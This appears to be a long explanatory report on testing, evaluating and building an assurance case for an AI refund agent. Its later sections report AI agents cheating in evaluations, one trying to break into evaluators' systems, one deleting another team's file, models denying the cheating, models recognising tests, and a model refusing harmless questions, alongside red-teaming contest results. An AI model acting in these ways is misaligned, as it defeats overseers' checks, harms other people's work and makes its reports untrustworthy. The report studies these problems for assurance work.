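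The name test uses the same logic as the CV studies behind the bias audit. Researchers in those studies did not need to know which applicants deserved an interview, only that the name should make no difference.

This can save a lot of labelling. If a clerk labels 100 ineligible requests and a language model writes 50 rewordings of each, the shop has 5,000 tests from only 100 labels. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe a tool that automates this kind of work. They applied 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on four sets of language tasks, in more than 561,000 runs. These models are now old, so current models may not have the same faults.

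Someone still has to check whether the reported violations are real faults. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which covers experiments with the same tool, includes a manual check of 937 violations, of which only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms occurred because it is hard to change a text automatically and be sure that the relation still holds. For instance, a rewording that turns "I tried them on" into "I wore them" changes the facts of the refund request, so the agent would be right to change its decision.

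Randomness can also mislead the tester. Suppose the agent pays a certain ineligible request 10% of the time, whatever the wording. If the tester runs the original and one rewording once each, the decisions will differ 18% of the time, and the tester may blame the wording. The agent has a fault in either case, but the developers would be looking for the wrong one. Running each version several times would show whether the wording affects how often the agent pays.

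A metamorphic test also can't detect an agent that is consistently wrong. An agent that paid everybody would pass any relation that only requires two decisions to match, including the name test. The 100 labels guard against this by tying the relation to decisions that a person has checked. An agent that refused everybody would still pass the labelled tests, so the shop needs a second set of relations that start from eligible requests.

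### Nine tests in place of 81

Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together. The agent might handle late requests correctly and gift cards correctly, but wrongly pay late requests that involve gift cards because the database stores a gift card's sale date in a different place. Testing each condition separately would miss this, and testing every combination soon requires too many tests. Combinatorial testing looks for a small set of tests that includes every combination of a chosen size, most commonly every pair, which is called pairwise testing.

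Take four factors with three values each: the age of the purchase, the condition of the goods, the method of payment and the language of the message. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 full combinations, but these nine tests include every pair of values:

| Test | Age of purchase | Condition | Payment | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | Unworn | Card | English |
| 2 | 10 days | Worn | Gift card | Spanish |
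| 3 | 10 days | Broken on arrival | Instalments | French |
| 4 | 30 days | Unworn | Gift card | French |
| 5 | 30 days | Worn | Instalments | English |
| 6 | 30 days | Broken on arrival | Card | Spanish |
| 7 | 45 days | Unworn | Instalments | Spanish |
| 8 | 45 days | Worn | Card | French |
| 9 | 45 days | Broken on arrival | Gift card | English |

Four factors form six pairs, and each has nine possible pairs of values, so there are 54 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers six of them, so at least nine tests are needed. The nine tests in this table cover each pair of values exactly once. The late request with a gift card is test 9.

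The nine tests cover only a third of the combinations of three values, 36 out of 108. If the agent fails only on late requests for worn goods bought with a gift card, none of the nine will find the fault. How much this matters depends on how many conditions a failure usually requires. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined failure reports from several kinds of ordinary software. One or two conditions were enough to cause most of the failures, and none required more than six.

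It would be risky to assume the same of a language model. A program branches on values such as the payment method, but a language model responds to the whole text, and a customer can word test 9 in many ways. The table still supplies good cases for metamorphic testing. Running 20 rewordings of each row five times each would give the shop 900 runs, spread evenly across the four factors.

### Differential testing, fuzzing and mutation testing

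Differential testing gives the same inputs to two versions of a system and checks where their outputs differ, using one version as the oracle for the other. The shop could run the refund agent alongside a second agent built on another company's model. If one pays and the other refuses, at least one is wrong, and a clerk needs to read only those cases.

Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence that their answer is correct than it seems. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran a million tests on them. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Similarly, two language models trained on much of the same text could easily share a mistaken idea of what a refund policy normally allows.

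Fuzzing feeds a system large amounts of random or nearly random data. In ordinary software, the tester usually looks for a crash, which needs no other oracle. A language model rarely crashes on a strange message, so fuzzing is more useful on the code around it, such as the payment tool. A tester can send the tool millions of inputs, including negative amounts and amounts written as "1.000,00", and check a few rules that should always hold: the tool never pays more than $200 on one request, never pays twice for the same item, and never refunds more than the customer paid.

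Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests finds faults. The tester plants small faults in the system and counts how many the tests detect. For the refund agent, the tester could change "30 days" to "60 days" in the instructions, delete the sentence about worn goods, or switch off the payment limit. If the tests catch 14 of 20 planted faults, the mutation score is 70%, and the six missed faults show which rules the tests don't properly check. This works well for code, but a planted fault in the instructions may have no effect. Even without the sentence about worn goods, the agent may still refuse to refund them, because most refund policies in its training data exclude them. When the tests don't detect a change, the tester has to decide whether they missed a fault or the change had no effect on the agent's behaviour.

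### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software also measure how much of the program their tests have run. Statement coverage counts the lines that were run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that occurred. Faults may go undetected when coverage is low, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never ran, but even high coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct.

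A neural network has very little code of this kind. Nearly every input runs the same lines, and the behaviour depends on the learned weights. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons (the network's small computing units) whose output rises above a threshold for at least one test input. Their tool altered inputs until several networks trained for the same task disagreed, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier inputs had left inactive. It found thousands of errors in networks for driving, image recognition and malware detection. In one case, a driving network steered towards a guard rail when the image was darker.

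The errors were real, but later experiments cast doubt on whether neuron coverage had helped to find them. Li and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that the errors were probably found by searching for inputs that fool a network, since such inputs turn up almost everywhere, whether coverage is high or low. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues directly tested whether raising coverage improves a test set. They generated sets of test inputs with and without an added incentive to activate more neurons. The sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and produced a less balanced range of outputs.

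In ordinary code, a line that no test has run may contain an undetected fault. A neuron that no test has activated does not indicate a gap in testing in the same way, because a network spreads what it has learned over many neurons, and the same neuron may contribute to both right and wrong answers. ISO/IEC/IEEE nevertheless include neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, in their vocabulary, and count a neuron as activated if its value exceeds zero. An assessor should not treat a report of "95% neuron coverage" as evidence that a model works.

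More recent work on language models mostly tests them from the outside. Cho and colleagues use only inputs and outputs, which also suits a shop that rents a model and cannot see its neurons. Testers can examine what an agent has done as well as what it has written. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), Barres and colleagues had agents deal with simulated customers in retail, airline and telecoms tasks, and checked outcomes such as whether the database ended in the right state. For the refund agent, such a test would check the shop's records for the payment, even if the agent had politely claimed to have refused. The oracle is reliable, but people have to work out the correct final state for every task, which brings back the work of labelling.

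Coverage can still be useful if the tester counts something that matters to the shop. If the refund policy has 14 rules, the tester can check that each rule has at least one test on each side of its limit, such as day 30 and day 31.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the tester has finished looking for faults, the developers have fixed the ones found, and the agent now handles 300 new ineligible requests without paying any of them. Does this result support the team's claim that the agent pays fewer than 1% of ineligible requests?

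Let p be the chance that the agent wrongly pays an ineligible request. If the requests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 300 tests in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and an agent with a higher rate would pass less often. Statisticians therefore say that 300 clean tests put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The minimum number of tests for this result is 299. For other limits, the rule of three gives a simple approximation, in which n clean tests put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

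For the rule to hold, the requests must be representative, meaning that the tester draws them at random from the ineligible requests the agent will really face. They must also be independent. Suppose the 300 tests consist of 30 requests with ten rewordings each, and the agent always treats the rewordings of a request alike. The shop then has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. The 5,000 metamorphic tests are good for finding faults, but they can't be counted as 5,000 tests in this calculation.

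Teams can also spoil the result by accident. If the agent fails on one of the 300 requests and the developers correct the instructions until it passes, a second run on the same requests shows very little, because the developers have fitted the agent to them. A fresh sample avoids that problem, but each additional attempt still gives a faulty agent another chance to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three separate tests of 300 requests. An assessor should therefore ask how many times the team ran the test before the agent passed.

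The rule can also reject a good agent. If the true failure rate is 0.6%, the claim is correct, but the agent has only a 16% chance of completing 300 requests without a failure. A team that expects a few failures would do better to plan a larger test and use a confidence interval, which allows for them.

The table shows how many clean tests are needed for stricter limits and how long the shop would take to receive that many real ineligible requests at 2,000 a month.

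| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at 2,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Under 5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 15 months |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 125 years |

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to systems on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that confirming this rate by testing a single copy would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

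Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid so much testing. One is to measure how the failure rate falls as developers remove faults and project the trend forward, but they found that this also needs an excessive amount of testing. Another is to run several separately written versions of the program and take a vote on their outputs. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 runs and their failures were independent, both would fail together only once in ten billion runs. Butler and Finelli objected that showing this independence would take at least as much testing as before, and Knight and Leveson's experiment gave good reason to doubt that the failures are independent.

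Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that if a long run without failures is the only evidence, the system has only about a 50% chance of getting through another period of the same length without failing. Suppose the shop considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before it tests the refund agent. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m requests will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With n = 300, the chance of another 300 clean requests is 50%, and the chance of a clean month of 2,000 requests is 13%. The agent may still satisfy the 1% claim, which allows up to 19 wrong payments a month, but the board shouldn't expect a month with none.

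A flight computer has to be tested in real time, but an AI developer can run three million simulated refund conversations in parallel within days, so the testing need not take a million years. However, the simulated customers would have to resemble real ones extremely closely. Suppose that 0.1% of real requests are of a kind that the simulator never produces. The agent could fail on all of them, so even after a perfect result in the simulator, its real failure rate could be 0.1%, a thousand times the limit of one in a million. The tester would also need an oracle that could judge three million decisions with hardly any mistakes.

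A simulator would miss some requests, such as a trick that customers share with each other and will use because it works. Aircraft software has less of this problem because weather conditions are not chosen to make the software fail.

Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with similar systems. They judged that these could add to confidence but could not close such a large gap, and they doubted that society should rely on systems that need such low failure rates. Assurance cases combine this evidence with test results. The refund shop could more easily meet its strictest requirements by enforcing them outside the language model. The board may want near-certainty that the agent will never pay $20,000 on one request. No practical number of tests could establish this for the model, but a few lines of ordinary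 code in the payment tool can reject any amount above $200, and an engineer can check every path through them or even prove them correct. The proof would cover only this limit, and the code would not stop a trick that produces 1,500 payments of $200.

### What the testing standards ask for

The main international standards for software testing are the 29119 series, which ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. Part 1 explains the concepts and contains no requirements. To claim conformance, an organisation has to follow Part 2 on processes, Part 3 on documents or Part 4 on techniques. It may leave out some requirements if it explains what it has changed and why, and gets agreement.

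The series bases testing on risk, so the shop would use its risk register to decide where to test hardest. BSI's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 4* (2021), the British edition of the techniques standard, sets out 20 techniques, including combinatorial and metamorphic testing. For each, the tester models the part of the system under test, lists what the tests should cover, and writes test cases with inputs and expected results. The last step assumes somebody can provide an oracle. The standards also let the organisation decide when it has tested enough, so conformance shows that a team worked in an orderly way but doesn't show that its system rarely fails.

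Some testers reject the series. In 2014, the International Society for Software Testing organised a petition for its withdrawal, arguing that it did not reflect a consensus among professional testers. Critics also feared that teams would spend time on documents instead of looking for faults. Those documents are more useful to an assessor than to a developer, because an assessor can discover that the 300 clean results came from the third attempt only by reading a record of the tests the team planned, ran and abandoned.

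The 42119 series extends these standards to AI, but it is far from complete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (November 2025) applies the 29119 processes and documents to AI systems and adds tests for data quality and for models. Testers following it identify the risks of the particular system and choose their methods accordingly. The document is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

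The document also describes three companion parts as though they existed, but ISO had not published any of them at the last available check:

- **Part 3, verification and validation:** the committee took back a first draft in October 2025. A second, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, went forward for formal approval in February 2026. It covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation.
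- **Part 7, red teaming:** ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will give guidance on planning and reporting deliberate attacks on AI systems. The project began in April 2025.
- **Part 8, generative AI:** ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* will cover systems that take a written prompt and produce text. A working group has prepared a draft.

Part 8 is the closest match for the language model inside the refund agent, but it covers only text input and output, and the agent also moves money.

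## Machine learning evaluation: measuring what a model does

Machine learning evaluators estimate how often the refund agent fails, whereas software testers look for inputs that make it fail. Evaluators run the agent on a sample of tasks, score each result and report a rate with a margin of error. Suppose the shop's team runs the agent on 1,000 ineligible requests and the agent wrongly pays six, an error rate of 0.6%. The board needs to know whether this result supports the claim that the live agent will pay fewer than 1% of ineligible requests.

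### Held-out data, distribution shift and contamination

A developer who trains a model usually splits the data into three sets. The developer trains the model on the training set, compares versions of it on the validation set, and uses the test set only at the end. A model can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, so measuring how well it handles new cases requires held-out data, which played no part in building the model. The shop didn't train its language model, but its team wrote the agent's instructions and revised them whenever a trial request went wrong. The shop's held-out data are the requests that nobody consulted during those revisions.

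A held-out test predicts performance in use only if the test cases resemble the real ones and each kind of case is about as common in both. Researchers call a difference between them distribution shift. Suppose that 900 of the team's test requests were late and the agent wrongly paid two of them, while the other 100 concerned worn goods and it wrongly paid four. After the winter holidays, worn goods rise from 10% to 30% of ineligible requests. The agent's error rate for each kind of request stays the same, but its overall error rate rises from 0.6% to about 1.4%, or 27 wrong payments a month instead of 12.

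If the team knows the new mix, it can correct for this by giving the results on worn goods more weight. But four failures in 100 is weak evidence, compatible with a true failure rate from about 1.6% to 10%. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of request that the test left out, such as the shared trick. The right answers can also change while the requests stay the same. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, a request on day 20 becomes ineligible and the old label is wrong.

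Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For the refund agent, one assumption could be that worn goods make up no more than 20% of ineligible requests, because the estimated error rate passes 1% just above that share.

Contamination is a different failure, in which test cases or their answers get into the training data. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of a benchmark's problems and can solve half of the others. It will score 65%, although it would solve only 50% of new problems. Public benchmarks are especially at risk, because developers collect training text from the web. The shop's private records are safer, unless the team has pasted some of them into the agent's instructions as examples.

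### From a quality to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. The claim is whatever someone concludes from the score.

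For the refund agent, the phenomenon is obedience to the policy when a customer isn't entitled to a refund. The team has to define this before running any tests. It must decide whether a store voucher or half a refund counts as a payment, and whose mistake it is if the agent passes a doubtful case to a clerk who then pays. If the team settles these questions after seeing the results, it can nearly always find a definition that brings the rate below 1%.

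The test tasks can be a random sample of last year's ineligible requests, though customers wrote those to human clerks and may write differently to a machine. The clerks' eligibility labels also need checking. If ten of the 1,000 requests were actually eligible and the agent correctly paid all ten, 16 payments would be counted as wrong, ten of them because of the clerks' errors. Label quality matters far more at error rates this low than for a model that fails a third of its tasks.

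The evaluator then has to set how the model receives each task, including its instructions, its tools and the amount of text it may produce. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's results page for a programming benchmark, sets out all of these. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the test environments, the token limits and the software that connects models to the tasks. It then ran important models again, and their performance improved significantly. A score therefore describes a model in a particular setup, so the shop should test the agent with the exact instructions and tools it will use when live.

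Scoring is easy for the 1% claim, because the payment record shows whether money left the account. The report should give the number of requests and wrong payments, the margin of error, the versions and dates, any cases the team left out and any earlier attempts. Epoch AI reports omissions well. It leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its machines, and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points.

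### Models as judges

The payment record can't show whether the agent explained a refusal accurately, and nobody at the shop can read 20,000 conversations a month. Evaluators often use another language model, called a model judge, for this kind of work. It is cheap and fast, but it also makes mistakes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured some of those mistakes. In the study, 18 models answered 544 questions that most people find easy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers against a key. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from another company, then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% of them as possibly right, or about 0.3% of all answers. This is a low error rate, but the review did not look for wrong answers that the judge had accepted. The questions also had short, objective answers. On the vaguer question of why an answer had failed, Claude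 Fable 5.2 and a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

Even a good judge can swamp a rare failure with false alarms. Suppose a judge reads the agent's 1,000 test conversations, catches 90% of the wrong payments and mistakenly flags 1% of the correct refusals. It will flag about 15 conversations, of which only five are real failures, and the team will report 1.5% instead of 0.6%. There is a standard correction:

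true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With these numbers it gives (1.53% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.6%, which is below the board's limit. But the answer depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the team thought that rate was 0.5%, the estimate from the same 15 flags would be 1.2%, which is above the limit. People would have to label thousands of conversations to know the false alarm rate that precisely. It would take less work for clerks to read every flagged conversation, plus a random sample of the others to see what the judge misses.

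### What six wrong payments in 1,000 establish

The six wrong payments came from one sample, and another 1,000 requests might have produced three or ten. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For rare failures, statisticians favour the Wilson interval. If p̂ is the measured rate, n the number of requests and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

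[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p̂ = 0.006 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.3%. The measured rate is below 1%, but the true rate may not be, so the test has neither established nor refuted the claim. The whole interval would have been below 1% only if there had been three or fewer wrong payments. The better-known formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is very inaccurate when failures are rare, and it gives an interval of zero width when there are none. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues used Wilson's formula where a model solved all 136 of their groups of questions at least once, which gives an interval of 97.3% to 100%.

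Like the rule of three, this calculation assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose the team actually collected 100 requests and wrote nine rewordings of each, making 100 groups of ten whose results agree only partly. Survey statisticians measure the lost information with the design effect, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

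With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. Dividing 1,000 by 2.8 gives an effective sample of about 357, and the interval widens to between 0.2% and 2.1%. A correlation of 0.2 is plausible, since Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 among the 12 best models on questions written in groups of four variants. At 0.09, the shop's effective sample would be about 550. The correlation may be different for reworded refund requests, but six failures are too few for the shop to estimate it well.

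If the true rate is 0.6%, the team needs to test about 4,200 independent requests for a four-in-five chance that the whole interval falls below 1%. If the requests come in groups of ten with the same correlation, it needs nearly 12,000. The shop receives 2,000 ineligible requests a month, so a little over two months of real requests would provide the 4,200.

### Consistency

An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed. One agent might always pay the same 0.6% of ineligible requests and never pay the rest. Another might pay any ineligible request 0.6% of the time. The second is worse for a shop whose customers can try again, because someone who sends the same ineligible request 100 times has about a 45% chance of being paid at least once.

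Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure consistency. They ran each question six times and estimated the chance that four runs would all be correct. If a model gets five of the six right, its accuracy on a single try is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no error, so its consistency score is 33%. They then multiplied the scores of the four variants in each group to estimate the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

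| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. The stricter test also widened small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on a single try and by 29 points on all 16, partly because it sometimes refused harmless questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions a model always got wrong and the other half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

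These figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and nobody measured whether people could get 16 out of 16.

The most useful detail for the refund shop may be that errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer hardly helped with these. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 67% to 70% on images. If the agent judges photographs of broken goods, a test that uses only written requests will not reveal this weakness.

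### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. A precise score can still have poor construct validity, because a larger sample makes the score more precise without changing what the test measures.

Bean and colleagues list several ways to check construct validity. For the refund test, content validity would require the test to cover every rule in the policy. Predictive validity would require its results to predict the wrong payments that warehouse staff later discover. Discriminant validity would require it to separate obedience to the policy from other qualities. The test fails this last check because an agent that refuses everybody would get a perfect score.

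To see how well published benchmarks do, Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened them, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection of 445 benchmarks and assessed each one. Some of the results were:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality to be measured | 78.2% |
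| Chose at least some tasks by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions that did appear, 47.8% were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many possible meanings, so two benchmarks for it could rank the same models differently. Bean and colleagues also show how a borrowed test can mislead. A mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict performance on awkward numbers.

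The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who separately assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review covers only academic papers up to 2024, so it may not describe the private tests that AI companies run today. But the low figure for statistical tests doesn't depend on fine judgement, so it does show that most of the reviewed papers ranked models without checking whether the differences could be due to chance.

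### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

A benchmark can also start out valid and become less so over time. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check the repair. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500 for the benchmark, which became the industry's usual measure of programming ability.

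In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is faulty scoring. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name or checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's audit implies a share of at least 16% (82 of the 500 problems).

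If those 82 problems can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so there was little room left to improve without such knowledge.

The other reason is contamination. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark, all three reproduced parts of the problems or their official solutions, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a detail that appeared in the software's later release notes but not in the problem. A higher score at the top of the scale could therefore reflect better memory of the answers.

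Poor repairs also passed the tests. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation, asked people who maintain such projects to judge repairs that had passed, and they would have rejected roughly half. The repairs came from agents of 2024 and 2025, which had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do. The result does show that an agent scored as solving 60% of the problems had not necessarily written usable repairs for 60% of them.

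Benchmark designers now try to slow this decline by keeping questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the rest. But outsiders can't check private questions for the kind of defect OpenAI found in public ones. The refund shop has an easier solution, since customers send it new test material every month.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, skilled people try to make the system misbehave. This covers attacks that an ordinary evaluation, which uses a random sample of requests, would probably miss. The most valuable result is a working attack that developers can reproduce and use to fix the underlying flaw.

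Some red teaming is done on a large scale. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran a month-long public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Participants made 1.8 million attempts to provoke 44 harmful behaviours in 22 models, and about 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a later contest from November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. The two contests had different models and targets, so the lower overall rate doesn't prove that models became safer.

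A success rate per attempt is easy to misread. At 0.3%, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some are far better than others. Nearly three-quarters of the participants in the November contest never succeeded.

One reliable trick would be enough to defeat the refund agent, because anyone could copy it. The shop should therefore ask its red team how much skill and time the best attack required, rather than what share of attempts worked. If testers find a trick in an afternoon, the 20% monthly chance in the risk register is probably too low. If they find none in 40 hours, the shop has learned that those testers, with that access, would need more than 40 hours, but someone with more patience or a new idea could still find one.

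### Models that cheat

Every score so far rests on the assumption that the model did the task as intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how often this assumption fails. AISI uses "cheating" to mean reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task forbids or was never meant to allow, without implying an intention to deceive. In its cybersecurity evaluations, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within stated rules.

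All five models tested tried to cheat in some runs. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, reports the highest rate for GPT-5.4, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), and the lowest for Claude Mythos Preview, at 7.8%. These are minimum figures, because the model AISI used to search the records may have missed some cases. In one evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model tried to get into AISI's testing systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

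When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore has people read the records of the evaluations it publishes, and it believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results. But reading the records takes time, and developers release new models quickly.

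Gray Swan measured cheating on more ordinary work and found large differences between models. Averaged over 25 scenarios, agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free some storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

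With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% may be due to chance, but the difference between 1% and 60% is too large for that. The larger difference shows that cheating is not an unavoidable result of capability. AISI likewise found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes much of the variation to training.

Detection is the weak point in all these measurements. NIST has used an automated tool to search old evaluation records for cheating and had people confirm each case it reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cheating the tool missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can automatically register when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for these planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find others.

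Cheating can make a capability score too high. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and reviewers find that it cheated on eight of those 60. Without cheating, it might have solved anywhere from none to all of the eight, so its real score lies between 52 and 60. An assessor can report that range if the reviewers found every case of cheating.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use poses a harder problem, because it could behave well in the test without breaking any rule. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That model is now old, and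 the experiment measured only whether models can recognise tests. A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would elsewhere.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results can be badly misleading. Suppose the refund agent recognises 80% of the team's requests as tests and never wrongly pays those, but wrongly pays 3% of the requests it takes to be real. The team will measure a wrong-payment rate of 0.6% (0.2 × 3%), while the rate for real customers will be 3%, or 60 wrong payments a month. A larger test would only narrow the interval around the wrong number, and better statistics can't correct the error, just as they can't correct for contamination or a poor choice of tasks.

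The shop can make its tests harder to distinguish from real use by running the agent on live requests and real orders for a few weeks, with only the payment tool disconnected, while clerks make the actual decisions. After release, warehouse staff can inspect a random sample of returned goods. If the test predicted 12 wrong payments a month and the sample indicates 60, the shop will know that the test was misleading, even if nobody can tell whether customers or the agent's behaviour changed.

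## Assurance cases: joining the evidence into an argument

Suppose the shop's evidence about its refund agent now includes the risk register, 300 clean tests from before the supplier's latest model update, 1,000 tests from after the update with six wrong payments, and a report from testers who attacked the agent for 40 hours without finding a way to trick it. A manager and a colleague could disagree about whether to launch, one citing the 300 clean tests and the other the six wrong payments. Somebody still has to work out which results apply to the version that will go live, what they establish together and what evidence is missing.

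An assurance case is a written argument that links a main claim to smaller claims and evidence, and explains why the evidence is enough. Engineers call it a safety case if the main claim is that a system is acceptably safe. Ashmore and colleagues, who surveyed the evidence developers can collect about machine learning, note that the structure of the argument must also be credible.

### Where safety cases come from

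The practice began in the British nuclear industry. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament passed a law in 1959, revised in 1965, requiring nuclear operators to hold a licence and produce a safety case. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea through six industries. The offshore oil industry had to adopt safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, wanted operators to write them mainly to assure themselves, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. Railways followed in 1994 and defence equipment in 1996. In aviation, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, treats a safety case as a way to get a service approved, but aircraft certification does not require one.

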